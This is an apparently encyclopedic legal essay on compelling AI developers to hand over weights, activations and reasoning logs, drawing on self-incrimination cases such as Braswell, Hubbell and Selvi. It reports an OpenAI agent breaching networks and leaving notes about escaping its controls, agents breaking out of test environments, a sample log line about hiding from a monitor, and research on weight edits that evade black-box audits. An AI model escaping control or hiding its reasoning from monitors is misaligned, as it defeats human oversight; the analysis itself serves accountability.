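# The law of compelled access to an AI system's internal states

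## What an AI system's internal states are, and who can demand them

Compelled access to an AI system's internal states means using legal authority to obtain what a model stores or computes apart from its final answer. Internal states include the stored numbers that make up the model, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Regulators, courts and auditors ask for this material when the answer alone does not explain what a system did. No single body of law governs these demands, and arguments about them draw on older rules on compelled testimony, brain data, trade secrets, expert evidence and inspection.

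According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks in July 2026, ending in a days-long breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the demand covered notes the model had left for itself about escaping its controls. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena.

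Suppose an authority in such a case asks the developer for the agent's reasoning logs, its activations during the intrusion, and the model's weights. The developer can copy the logs if it kept them. It probably never stored the activations. The weights are the product itself, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model.

### One loan refusal, four kinds of material

Suppose a bank uses a developer's language model to decide on loans. An applicant asks for €8,000, and the model refuses, citing two missed payments last year. Before answering, it wrote that her income covers the instalments, that she missed two payments, that her postcode has a high default rate, and that the loan should be refused. The letter she receives does not mention her postcode.

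The weights are the stored numbers, fixed after training, that determine how the model responds. They already exist as a file on the developer's servers and are the same for every applicant. Nobody can find this applicant's refusal by reading the weights, but an examiner who has them can run her application again, changing one detail at a time, and observe what happens inside the model.

Activations are the numbers the model computes inside itself while it processes this one application. They disappear as the computation moves on, and developers have little reason to keep them because they take up so much storage. A model with 80 layers that computes 8,192 numbers per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) produces 655,360 numbers per token, or about 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each. An application file of 2,000 tokens would produce 2.6 gigabytes, and an agent that worked through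 a million tokens would produce 1.3 terabytes. Someone must therefore record activations while the model runs, or recreate them later by feeding the same text through the same weights. Recreating them requires the exact version of the model and a complete log, and differences in hardware or software can still change the numbers slightly. An order to preserve weights and logs therefore preserves most of what is needed to recreate the activations.

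The chain-of-thought is the text the model writes as it works towards an answer, here the lines about income, payments and postcode. It exists if somebody logged it. It may be hard to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning in a report on misbehaving agents. The chain-of-thought also may not contain all of the model's reasoning, and its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually led to the answer, has to be established by evidence.

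An activation reading is a statement about what activations represent, and it doesn't exist until someone produces it with an interpretability tool such as a probe. To build a probe, an analyst gathers activations from many applications, some by foreign-born applicants and some not, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The probe might return a score of 0.9 for "foreign-born" on the disputed refusal, even though neither the letter nor the chain-of-thought mentions the applicant's origin. The analyst chose the question, the examples and the threshold, so the reading resembles an expert's report more than a document from the files. An ordinary demand for documents covers only what the recipient already holds, so an authority that wants a reading may have to produce one itself, which requires access to the model.

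Readings are also limited at present. Researchers have located representations of factual knowledge and of sentiment inside models, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that current methods are far from able to fully explain an agent's behaviour over a long task. A single loan refusal is much easier to explain than an intrusion lasting days. Showing that something is absent is harder still. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), it is a largely unsolved problem whether the tools can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when the model's weights are public.

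### What the customer sees of the reasoning

The bank may never have seen the line about the postcode, because some developers hide the chain-of-thought from customers or show only a summary. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, no setting returns the raw text. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field. In both cases they also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back unchanged so that the model can continue the conversation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries on request and an encrypted version for customers who do not let OpenAI store their data.

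A subpoena to the bank would therefore produce, at best, a summary and a block of encrypted text that the bank cannot read. Only the developer can supply the original. For customers whose data OpenAI does not store, the only lasting copy may be the encrypted one in the customer's own files. The authority would then need to get the encrypted text from the customer and the key from OpenAI.

Davies and Bearman accept two reasons for withholding raw reasoning from the public. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Neither reason is a strong argument against disclosing it to a regulator under a duty of confidence, and Davies and Bearman recommend access for governments, accredited researchers and other qualified third parties.

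### From black-box to white-box access

An examiner with black-box access can only query a model and see its outputs, while white-box access lets the examiner inspect its weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes gradients, which measure how the output would shift if a number in the model changed slightly, in white-box access. Itptus code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results in a separate class called outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as white-box. If an order grants "white-box access" without listing the items covered, the parties may dispute which definition applies.

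Partial arrangements between the two are often called grey-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out who typically has which level of access. The middle column applies the levels to the bank's model.

| Access | What an examiner could do with the loan model | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and compare the answers | Outside researchers, civil-society groups, users |
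| Grey-box | Also read documentation and test protocols, and run tests under controlled conditions | Trusted outside auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | Also inspect weights and record activations | The developer's own teams, some regulators |

Outside assessors get less access in practice than the table suggests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of leading developers still rely on public information and public products.

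Black-box access ranks lowest, but it is more useful than that suggests because it lets an examiner test how the real system behaves, whatever its developer believes about it. For example, an examiner can submit the same application under fifty postcodes and count the refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as the minimum any auditor should have. Queries can't reproduce an agent's intrusion, however, because it happened once, in networks that have since changed, so an examiner has to rely mostly on the records.

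An auditor who can only query a model can also miss deliberate tampering. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited the stored numbers of credit-scoring and similar models to flip the decision for one chosen person. The edits add up for that person and cancel out for everybody else. On four standard datasets, one of them with about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, the researchers could reverse the decision for every person they tested except one, while the model's overall error score stayed within 1 per cent of the original. The edited model still answers queries consistently and performs well, but an auditor with the code and training data can discover the unedited model and so expose the change. Even that access would not catch a developer who trains many models without tampering and keeps the one that gives the convenient answer; only a plan registered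 before training would reveal that choice. The test models were collections of decision trees, far smaller than a language model, though the mathematical result also covers neural networks whose last layer is large enough.

Few existing rules go deep enough to compel access to an AI system's internal states. According to a survey of insurance rules by Chou and colleagues, the model bulletin of the American state insurance commissioners provides access only to documentation. A Colorado statute adds black-box testing in some cases, and California's rules on car-insurance pricing extend to the model or its formula.

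### The legal routes

An authority or a litigant can reach this material in five main ways:

- In a request for information, a regulator puts written questions to the company and asks for supporting documents.
- A subpoena orders the recipient to hand over material or to testify, and a court can punish refusal.
- In an inspection, officials examine premises, records or the system itself, as Article 92 of the EU's AI Act permits for general-purpose models.
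- Through discovery, a party to a lawsuit obtains evidence from its opponent, and sometimes from outsiders, before trial.
- Under a condition of a licence or contract, the company grants access in return for permission to operate, a sale or an assessment.

Several legal routes to access were in use by the end of 2026. The European Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after agents from both companies had broken out of test environments. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) reported that the Commission was still studying the replies and might open formal proceedings within weeks. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for details of model security and risk (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A public-interest law group also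 sued OpenAI over the breach (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and a suit that survives the early motions normally leads to discovery. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually negotiate contractual access case by case, on terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

The applicant herself may have a right to an explanation, but this is a weaker tool. EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about certain automated decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that lawmakers framed such duties around systems and decisions and did not have a readable transcript of a machine's reasoning in mind. A company could well satisfy these duties by reconstructing the inputs, steps and outcome, without producing the chain-of-thought.

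### Who might object

The company is the most likely to object, usually on the ground that the material is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Model Maps* (2026) anticipates this objection even to rules that would only require developers to name the data and models they built on. The objection is stronger for weights, because a leak would give away the whole product.

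Employees' interests can differ from the company's. Engineers wrote the agent's instructions, approved its permissions and discussed its behaviour, and the logs may show who knew what. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defines "OpenAI" in its subpoena to include employees, officers and board members.

Users may object because the logs contain their data. The loan applicant's income and missed payments appear in her application and again in the chain-of-thought, and anyone who receives the bank's full logs also receives every other applicant's finances. Weights raise this concern much less, although models can memorise pieces of their training data.

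The fourth possible objector, the AI system, is hypothetical because current law does not treat it as a person. It cannot hold a privilege, own its data or instruct a lawyer. The law shields human minds from some kinds of compulsion, but describing a model's chain-of-thought as "reasoning" or "thinking" does not extend that protection to the model. Anyone who wants to extend it has to identify the interest a given rule protects, such as dignity, bodily integrity or freedom from self-accusation, and then argue that a model has that interest or that a human has it on the model's behalf.

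The same demand can therefore meet several objections, each of which may cover only part of the material. The applicant can ask a court to black out her income but has no claim to keep the weights secret, while the developer can seek to protect the weights but has little claim to keep her income private. Every case on compelled access involves deciding who may object, on what ground, and what the material proves once the authority has it.

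## Braswell v. United States: compelled testimony and why a company cannot refuse to incriminate itself

An AI developer under criminal investigation might refuse to hand over an agent's logs because they would help convict the company. An individual in the United States can sometimes refuse on that ground, since the Fifth Amendment gives people a privilege against self-incrimination. Under the collective-entity rule, companies and other organisations have no such privilege. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), holding that an officer who has custody of a company's records must produce them even if doing so would incriminate him personally.

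The privilege against self-incrimination still matters for AI developers because their employees keep it for their own testimony. The legal test for testimony also helps assess the initially plausible claim that a model's chain-of-thought is a kind of confession.

### Compulsion, incrimination and testimony

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody may be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". Courts have drawn three requirements from those words, and a person must meet all three to refuse a demand. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered each one in *USA v. Payne* (2024). California officers stopped a parolee named Payne over his car's window tint, and he refused to give them the passcode to his phone. By his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, he was handcuffed in a patrol car when an officer grabbed his thumb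 and used it to unlock the phone. A video on the phone showed cash, a money-counting machine and bags of what the officers took to be fentanyl.

The first requirement is compulsion, which exists when the state overbears a person's free will. Payne's case easily met it, because officers grabbed his thumb while he was handcuffed and used it to unlock his phone. The second is incrimination, which courts read broadly to cover anything the person reasonably believes a prosecutor could use against him or could use to find other evidence. Payne's case met this requirement too, since the phone led the officers to a house and then to drug charges.

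Third, the compelled act must be testimonial, meaning that it communicates the person's own knowledge or belief. Payne said nothing when the officer used his thumb to unlock his phone, so he had to argue that the unlocking itself communicated something, and the court disagreed.

### Blood samples, keys and combinations

The modern line between physical and testimonial evidence comes from *Schmerber v. California* (1966). At a police officer's direction, a physician took blood from a man suspected of drunk driving, over his objection, and the prosecution used the alcohol reading at his trial. The Supreme Court allowed this because the blood, though incriminating, did not require him to tell the police anything. Courts apply the same reasoning to fingerprints, line-ups, and samples of handwriting or voice. A handwriting sample counts as physical evidence even though the suspect writes new words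 to produce it, because the police use the shape of the letters, not the meaning of the words.

Courts now use the definition of "testimonial" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Doe v. United States* (1988). A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, was investigating a man suspected of fraud involving oil cargoes. Banks in the Cayman Islands and Bermuda refused to release his records without his consent, so prosecutors asked a court to make him sign a form directing any bank where he might have an account to disclose his records. The form named no bank and did not admit that any account existed.

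The Court held, by eight votes to one, that Doe had to sign the form. To be testimonial, a communication must itself state a fact or disclose information, explicitly or by implication, and the form did neither. Doe had argued that any statement is testimonial if prosecutors can use its content to find evidence. The Court replied that this confuses whether a statement is testimonial with whether it is incriminating. The same mistake is easy to make with AI logs, because they are made of words and may be extremely damaging.

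Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that the state may force a suspect to surrender the key to a strongbox but may not force him to reveal the combination to his wall safe. The majority accepted the comparison and answered that signing the form was more like surrendering the key. Courts have used the comparison ever since.

In *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), a drunk-driving suspect gave police both physical and testimonial evidence. Police asked Muniz routine questions and then asked for the date of his sixth birthday, which he could not give. The Supreme Court treated his slurred speech as physical evidence, like blood. By five votes to four, it held that his answer about the birthday was testimonial because the jury would infer his confusion from what he said. Pennsylvania had argued that the answer revealed only a physical fact, how well his brain was working. The majority held that the answer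 was still testimonial because the state had learned that fact by making him answer a question.

### What a person admits by handing over documents

Most demands for AI material ask for existing records, to which the privilege applies differently. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), tax investigators demanded papers that accountants had already prepared and taxpayers had passed to their lawyers. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect the papers' contents, however incriminating, because the state had not compelled anyone to write them.

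The Court did recognise that producing documents, which lawyers call the act of production, can itself be testimonial. Someone who complies with a subpoena admits that the documents exist, that he has them, and that he believes they are the ones described. In *Fisher* these admissions made no difference, because the government already knew that the papers existed and who held them. Their existence was a "foregone conclusion", and the taxpayers would have added little or nothing by conceding it.

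*United States v. Hubbell* (2000), which FindLaw reproduces, set a limit on that exception. Webster Hubbell, a lawyer, had pleaded guilty to fraud and tax evasion and promised to help a special prosecutor with a separate investigation. The prosecutor suspected he was breaking that promise and served him in prison with a subpoena for 11 broad categories of documents. One category covered every document relating to any source of money his family had received since January 1993. Hubbell invoked the privilege, and the prosecutor obtained an order granting Hubbell immunity. Hubbell then produced 13,120 pages, and the prosecutor used their contents to charge him with new tax and fraud offences.

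The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the charges. Hubbell had needed "the contents of his own mind" to work out which papers matched the categories, and the Court compared the task to answering a long list of written questions. The government argued that any businessman has financial records, so their existence was a foregone conclusion. The Court disagreed because the prosecutor had not known that these papers existed or where they were. Immunity for the act of production therefore also barred the prosecutor from using evidence derived from that act.

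Both decisions depend on how much the authority already knows and how precisely it asks. A person needs little judgement to answer a demand for all of one agent's logs between two dates, but to answer a demand for every record "relating to deceptive behaviour" he must decide what counts as deceptive, and his selection then reveals what he thinks.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, agreed with the result in *Hubbell* but suggested that the Court might have defined "witness" too narrowly. Dictionaries from the time of the Constitution also defined the word to include anyone who furnishes evidence. If the Court adopted that reading, individuals could refuse to hand over incriminating papers regardless of what the act of producing them communicated. That reading alone would not give companies a privilege.

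### Two appeals courts on one thumbprint

The difference between a key and a combination is hard to apply to phones, since a thumbprint can now unlock a phone as a passcode does. The Ninth Circuit treated Payne's thumb like a key because using it required no thought from him, and the officer could have pressed it to the phone while he was unconscious. Payne argued that a thumbprint deserves the same protection as a passcode because both open the phone. The court answered that the test is whether the act draws on the contents of the mind, regardless of its result.

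Nine months later, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Brown*. FBI agents had made Schwartz, a defendant charged over the attack on the Capitol, unlock his phone with his thumbprint. The trial court found that the agents had compelled him but that unlocking the phone was not testimonial. The appeals court held that it was. Law360's *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol* reports that the judges compared the unlocking to a lie-detector test, which uses a bodily response as evidence of guilt. By opening the phone, Schwartz had revealed that he controlled it and knew which finger would work.

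The courts disagreed partly because the facts differed. The officer chose Payne's thumb and moved it himself. Schwartz opened the phone in response to a command, according to an extract from the later opinion in *D.C.Cir.: Compelling defendant to unlock his phone was a 5A testimonial act*. The Ninth Circuit had warned that its answer might have been different if Payne had been told to choose the finger.

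The courts' reasoning still conflicts on what unlocking a phone proves. The D.C. Circuit held that it disclosed the existence, authenticity and ownership of the documents inside. The Ninth Circuit had pointed out that a phone can store several people's fingerprints, so a match does not authenticate everything on it. The Ninth Circuit seems right on that narrower point.

Lower courts disagree as well. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* notes that several federal trial courts have sided with the Ninth Circuit, and state courts are divided. Schwartz's case will not settle the matter because, according to Police1, a presidential pardon ended it after the appeals court sent it back to decide whether any convictions had to be set aside. The split appears to remain open as of December 2026.

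The privilege against self-incrimination matters little to a large AI developer. If prosecutors want the key to its encrypted reasoning logs, the developer cannot invoke the privilege, because the key belongs to the company and a company has no such privilege. Whether the privilege applies becomes a serious question when an individual runs an agent at home and keeps the logs on a locked laptop.

### How Randy Braswell lost his privilege

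From 1965 to 1980, Randy Braswell bought and sold equipment, land, timber, and oil and gas interests in his own name. He then moved the business into a Mississippi corporation and later set up a second one, which owned the first. State law required three directors, so his wife and mother served alongside him. They were also officers, but neither had any authority over the business.

In August 1986 a federal grand jury subpoenaed Braswell, as president of both companies, for their books and records. He could deliver the records to an agent without testifying. Braswell accepted that the contents of the records were unprotected and that the companies had no privilege, but argued that the act of producing them would incriminate him personally. If he had still been trading in his own name, he would have had a chance to prove this, because the Supreme Court had upheld a sole trader's claim of the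 same kind in 1984.

The Court ruled against Braswell by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion relied on a line of cases that began with *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). Hale, a corporate officer, had personal immunity and tried to invoke the privilege against self-incrimination on the corporation's behalf. The Court held that a corporation is a "creature of the State" and that the state, having granted the corporation its powers, may inspect its books. In 1911 the Court ordered a company president to produce corporate books that might incriminate him, because he held them for the company.

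The rule was originally justified by the state's role in chartering corporations, but later decisions extended it to organisations the state had not created. The Court applied it to a labour union in 1944 and to a dissolved law firm with three partners in 1974. In both cases, the person holding the records held them as a representative of the organisation. The rule depended on that role, not on incorporation or size, so it applied to Braswell even though he and his companies were, in practice, the same.

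The Supreme Court reasoned from this that a company can act only through people, and that a custodian (the person who holds its records) performs the company's act when he hands them over. If he could refuse, the company would in effect have the privilege that the law denies it. The majority also worried that such refusals would make white-collar crime harder to prosecute, because most of the evidence is in the organisation's own files.

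Braswell proposed two ways around the problem. First, the company could appoint someone else to produce the records, but Braswell was probably the only person who knew where they were, and he insisted that he could not be made to help the substitute. Second, the government could grant him immunity for the act of production. If prosecutors later charged him, they would then have to prove that all their evidence came from independent sources, which the majority thought too heavy a burden.

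The Court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that the defendant personally handed over the records. They may still show that the company produced them, and the jury may conclude that the records are genuine and that someone in the defendant's position probably knew what they contained. The Court left open what should happen when the defendant is the company's only employee and officer, since any jury would then guess who handed over the records.

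Justice Kennedy wrote the dissent, joined by Justices Brennan, Marshall and Scalia. He agreed that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. But in his view the earlier cases had concerned the contents of company records, and none had presented a claim that the act of production was itself incriminating. He argued that this act drew on Braswell's own knowledge, and that calling him an agent did not change this. He noted that the subpoena named Braswell, and that the government had said it often names individuals so that it can make them comply. He also questioned the basis for the majority's limit, because if the delivery was only the company's act, nothing in the Fifth Amendment required anyone to hide it from the jury.

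That last objection is hard to answer. The majority had to treat the delivery as the company's act in order to compel it, but then protected Braswell from the consequences as though the act were partly his. Kennedy's position would still help an AI developer very little, because all nine justices agreed that the company itself must produce its records. EU law, by contrast, gives companies a limited right to refuse to admit an infringement.

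### A subpoena to an AI laboratory

Suppose a federal grand jury is investigating an intrusion by a laboratory's agent, and prosecutors want four things:

- (a) the stored reasoning logs from the intrusion
- (b) the model's weights
- (c) new runs of the model on the same inputs, with activations recorded
- (d) an engineer's written account of what one internal feature means. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have linked to some concept, such as concealment.

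The logs in (a) are the easiest case. They are company records that existed before the subpoena, so neither their contents nor the act of producing them gives the laboratory a ground for refusing. The engineer who keeps them must hand them over even if they show that she approved the agent's permissions, but at her own trial prosecutors could not tell the jury that she had delivered them.

A lone developer who runs an agent under his own name is in Hubbell's position. He could argue that producing the logs would admit that they exist and that the agent was his. The argument weakens if the victim's network records and the developer's computing bills already prove both. The legal form of the business also matters, because he would lose this argument if he incorporated, even though the logs would be the same.

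The weights in (b) raise even less of a Fifth Amendment problem, since a laboratory that sells access to a model cannot plausibly deny having its weights. Prosecutors may not know about an unreleased version, but the company must still produce it if the subpoena covers it. The laboratory's serious objections to surrendering weights concern trade secrets and security.

The new runs in (c) are harder to compel because the recordings do not exist yet, a problem that has little to do with self-incrimination. Prosecutors would need some authority beyond an ordinary subpoena to make the laboratory create them. One candidate is the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from certain lines. The Court considered how closely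 the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether investigators needed the help. The appeals court in *Doe* used the same act to justify the order to sign the consent form, but the Supreme Court did not review that point.

In February 2016 the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act against Apple. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but guessing the passcode risked erasing its data. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection. Apple objected that the act gave courts no such power and that the order would compel it to speak through code. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and warned that the same tool could endanger other phones. Later that month a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug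 case. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and the government dropped its demand, so no appeals court ruled on the dispute.

A laboratory would have a weaker case than Apple against an order to record activations. Apple had no connection to the shooting, while the laboratory built and ran the agent under investigation. Recording activations is also routine for many interpretability researchers, and doing it once does not weaken the security of other models. The burden could still be large if the agent processed millions of tokens, and an order to build a new interpretability tool would be much more like the order to Apple.

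Prosecutors might avoid the dispute by asking for access and having their own experts do the runs. The laboratory would then be surrendering a key, in Justice Stevens's sense, and the government would find the evidence itself. In civil lawsuits, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already allows a party to copy, test or sample certain items in its opponent's possession. Neither arrangement creates a self-incrimination problem for the company. Even an individual ordered to repeat a run on fixed inputs could expect the order to be compared to one for a handwriting sample, which is also new evidence made on demand.

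The engineer's account in (d) is the only one of the four items that is plainly testimonial, because she would have to create it by writing down what she knows and believes. The Supreme Court considered a similar demand in *Curcio v. United States* (1957), after a union official failed to produce the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Court held that he had a duty to produce the records but could not be forced to incriminate himself through his own testimony, and *Braswell* left that protection in place.

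The engineer can therefore refuse to answer if she reasonably fears that her answer would help a prosecutor convict her. A purely technical answer, such as that the feature becomes active when text mentions hidden files, may carry no such risk, but an answer that she noticed the feature in May and released the agent in June very likely would. If she faces no risk, she has no privilege and can be questioned under oath. Prosecutors can also grant her immunity and compel an answer, but under *Hubbell* they cannot then use that answer, or evidence derived from it, against her.

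The laboratory must still answer even if the engineer stays silent. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a case about written questions in a civil suit, the Supreme Court said that a company must appoint someone who can answer for it without incriminating themselves. A colleague could explain the feature using the laboratory's research notes. If the engineer had already described it in a memo at work, the memo is a company record, like the logs in (a).

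It is less certain whether an employee must hand over notes she kept privately. In one appeals court decision, available on Justia, a man held documents he had written while working for a corporation. The court found their contents unprotected because he had written them voluntarily, but it recognised that the act of handing them over might count as testimony.

### Whose testimony is a chain-of-thought?

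A defence lawyer might reply that reasoning logs differ from ordinary records because they are written in the first person and explain why the agent acted. An agent that writes "I should hide this from the monitor" seems to be confessing. Treating that statement as testimony would require identifying a witness who gave it.

The model cannot hold the privilege, which the Supreme Court has treated as belonging to natural persons since at least United States v. White, the 1944 union case. Even if a court made an exception, the log would not meet the compulsion requirement, because the model wrote it during the intrusion, before any authority demanded it. The contents of a human suspect's diary would not be protected in the same circumstances. Only the new runs in (c) would produce reasoning in response to an order.

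If the company is the witness, on the theory that it speaks through its product, the collective-entity rule defeats the claim. The only other possible witnesses are the engineers who wrote the agent's instructions. Those instructions may reveal what the engineers intended, but they wrote them voluntarily. The agent's subsequent reasoning does not communicate any engineer's memory of the event, and most likely none of them knew about it until they read the log.

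The lie-detector comparison in *Brown* does not help a company either. It concerns a person whose bodily responses would reveal what that person knows. An activation reading may resemble a lie-detector test in its method, but it reveals the contents of a model and does not force any human to disclose their thoughts.

Hearsay law similarly applies only to assertions by a person, under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested a man. It held that a marker the program placed automatically from its coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion,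 although a label typed in by hand would have been. The Fourth Circuit had reasoned similarly about a laboratory machine's readings of a blood sample in *United States v. Washington* (2007).

By that reasoning, model-generated text is not hearsay. The rule fits language models less well than it fits a map marker, because their output reads like a person's assertion and they can make errors that cross-examination cannot uncover. For now, the developer would have to challenge the log on other grounds, such as authenticity or the lack of evidence that it is faithful.

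One log can also contain statements by several people. In the loan case, the applicant's description of her income remains her statement when the model copies it into its reasoning, and the bank's instructions to the model remain the bank's. A probe's score of 0.9 for "foreign-born" is machine output, but an analyst who writes that the model took the applicant to be foreign-born is making her own assertion. The other side can insist on questioning the analyst about it.

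People can also adopt a machine's words. When the bank sends the applicant a letter citing two missed payments, the letter is the bank's statement even if a model wrote it, and she can use it against the bank as the statement of an opposing party. If nobody at the bank ever saw the line about her postcode, she can offer that line as evidence of how the model reached its decision, but not as the bank's statement.

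## Selvi v. State of Karnataka: compelled brain tests and the line between body and mind

American courts ask whether a compelled act communicates what a person knows. That test is hard to apply to a brain recording, because the examiner may learn what the subject remembers without the subject having to speak, write or move. Emily Murphy, a law professor interviewed by TalksOnLaw, says nobody really knows whether thoughts obtained this way count as testimony under the Fifth Amendment.

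In 2010, India's Supreme Court held in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* that the country's constitution bars the state from forcing anyone to undergo a brain test, a polygraph or an interrogation under drugs. Chief Justice Balakrishnan wrote for the three-judge bench.

### The drug, the polygraph and the brain test

Indian investigators often used the three techniques together, with court orders and without the subject's consent. In narcoanalysis, an anaesthetist injects sodium pentothal at a dose that leaves the subject half-conscious and talkative, and a forensic psychologist questions him. A polygraph records the subject's breathing, blood pressure and skin's electrical resistance while he answers questions. The examiner compares the subject's reactions to questions about the crime with those to control questions, which are designed to provoke a lie about something else.

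The brain electrical activation profile requires no answers from the subject. It relies on the P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a person encounters something he recognises as significant or surprising. The examiner attaches electrodes to the subject's scalp and presents words, pictures or sounds, called probes, some taken from the investigators' file and others unrelated to the crime. Suppose a killer used a knife with a blue handle and the police kept that detail secret. If the suspect's brain responds strongly to a picture of the blue handle but not to red, green or black ones, the examiner infers that he already knew about the knife.

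That inference can be wrong even when the recording is accurate. The suspect may have read about the knife in a newspaper, heard an officer mention it by accident, or seen the murder without taking part in it.

### Why the subject's silence did not settle the matter

Under Article 20(3) of the Indian Constitution, which resembles the Fifth Amendment, nobody accused of an offence "shall be compelled to be a witness against himself". Narcoanalysis was the easy case because the subject speaks. The state argued that the other two tests produce physical evidence, and precedent gave it some support. In 1954 the Supreme Court had described testimony as a "positive volitional act". In 1961 a majority had said that being a witness means imparting personal knowledge in speech or writing, and allowed the police to take fingerprints and handwriting samples.

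Balakrishnan kept the requirement of personal knowledge and dropped the requirement of speech or writing. People can convey knowledge by nodding or pointing, and the judges in 1961 could not have considered a brain test that did not exist until several years later. The test has much the same effect as a compelled answer because it draws on the subject's mind for knowledge that investigators could not otherwise get.

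The court distinguished these tests from a blood sample because the responses in them correlate directly with "mental faculties". That explanation is a little too broad, since a scan for concussion also concerns mental faculties. The better distinction is that the examiner uses the P300 to infer that the subject knows a particular fact.

The state's best argument was that the subject does nothing voluntary. The court treated this as a reason to protect him, because a test that extracts knowledge regardless of his wishes takes away his choice whether to speak. In *Payne*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit denied protection partly because officers could have used an unconscious man's thumb. The two outcomes are still compatible, because a thumbprint does not reveal a memory.

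Indian law also allows the state to use compelled statements for identification or for comparison with facts it already has. A brain test does not fall under this exception merely because the police choose the probes from their own file. When comparing the tests with demands for documents, Balakrishnan pointed out that investigators cannot have prior knowledge of a subject's thoughts and memories. They may know that the handle was blue without knowing whether the suspect knows it.

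Article 20(3) applies only where someone risks criminal charges, so it does not protect a person facing a civil suit or an administrative inquiry. The court therefore also relied on Article 21, which protects personal liberty. It held that forcing the tests on anyone, for any purpose, invades mental privacy and amounts to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

The government argued that the tests would help prevent terrorist attacks and would replace beatings by some police officers. Balakrishnan called the second argument circular, because the government was defending one kind of improper conduct by pointing to another. He also doubted that the tests would help in an emergency, since examiners need time to prepare them and interpret the results.

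### What the court still allowed

People may volunteer for the tests. They must have access to a lawyer, a magistrate must record their consent, and an independent body such as a hospital must carry out the test. Even then, the results are not admissible by themselves, because the subject has no conscious control over his responses. Evidence that the police find using the results is admissible, so if a volunteer's responses lead officers to a buried knife, the prosecution can use the knife but not the brain recording.

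The judgment itself raises a weakness in this compromise by quoting Justice Beetz of the Canadian Supreme Court. In a 1979 case about a hypnotised teenager, he wrote that a suspect in an ordinary interview can refuse each new question. Someone who has agreed to hypnosis or a truth drug loses that opportunity once the session begins. A volunteer for a brain test can still take off the electrodes, but by then the examiner may have recorded the response that matters.

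### Saunders and the suspect's will

The European Court of Human Rights drew a different line in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996). Ernest Saunders had run the drinks company Guinness during a takeover bid that government inspectors later investigated. He had to answer their questions in nine interviews or risk up to two years in prison. At his criminal trial, prosecutors read extracts from the transcripts to the jury over three days.

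The court held by sixteen votes to four that this use of Saunders's answers had made his trial unfair. The British government had argued that he had not incriminated himself because he had only denied wrongdoing. The court rejected this argument partly because prosecutors can use even a denial to make a defendant look dishonest.

According to the court, the right against self-incrimination mainly protects a person's will to remain silent. It does not cover material that has "an existence independent of the will of the suspect", such as documents seized under a warrant, or samples of breath, blood, urine and tissue.

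Judge Martens (1996), dissenting in *Case of Saunders v. The United Kingdom*, doubted this distinction. He asked why the state may force a suspect to supply incriminating data but not to make incriminating statements, when both override his will. A breath sample exists only because the driver blows into the machine. A PIN or password may exist only in the suspect's memory, and it is unclear how the court's test applies to it.

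A brain test exposes the same weakness. The suspect's memory of the knife existed before the investigation, and he can't easily alter his response, so the result resembles a blood sample. But the recording exists only because someone showed him the picture, and the test gave him no chance to stay silent. If the right protects the will to remain silent, the second argument is more convincing. The court did not have to decide between them, because the case concerned spoken answers.

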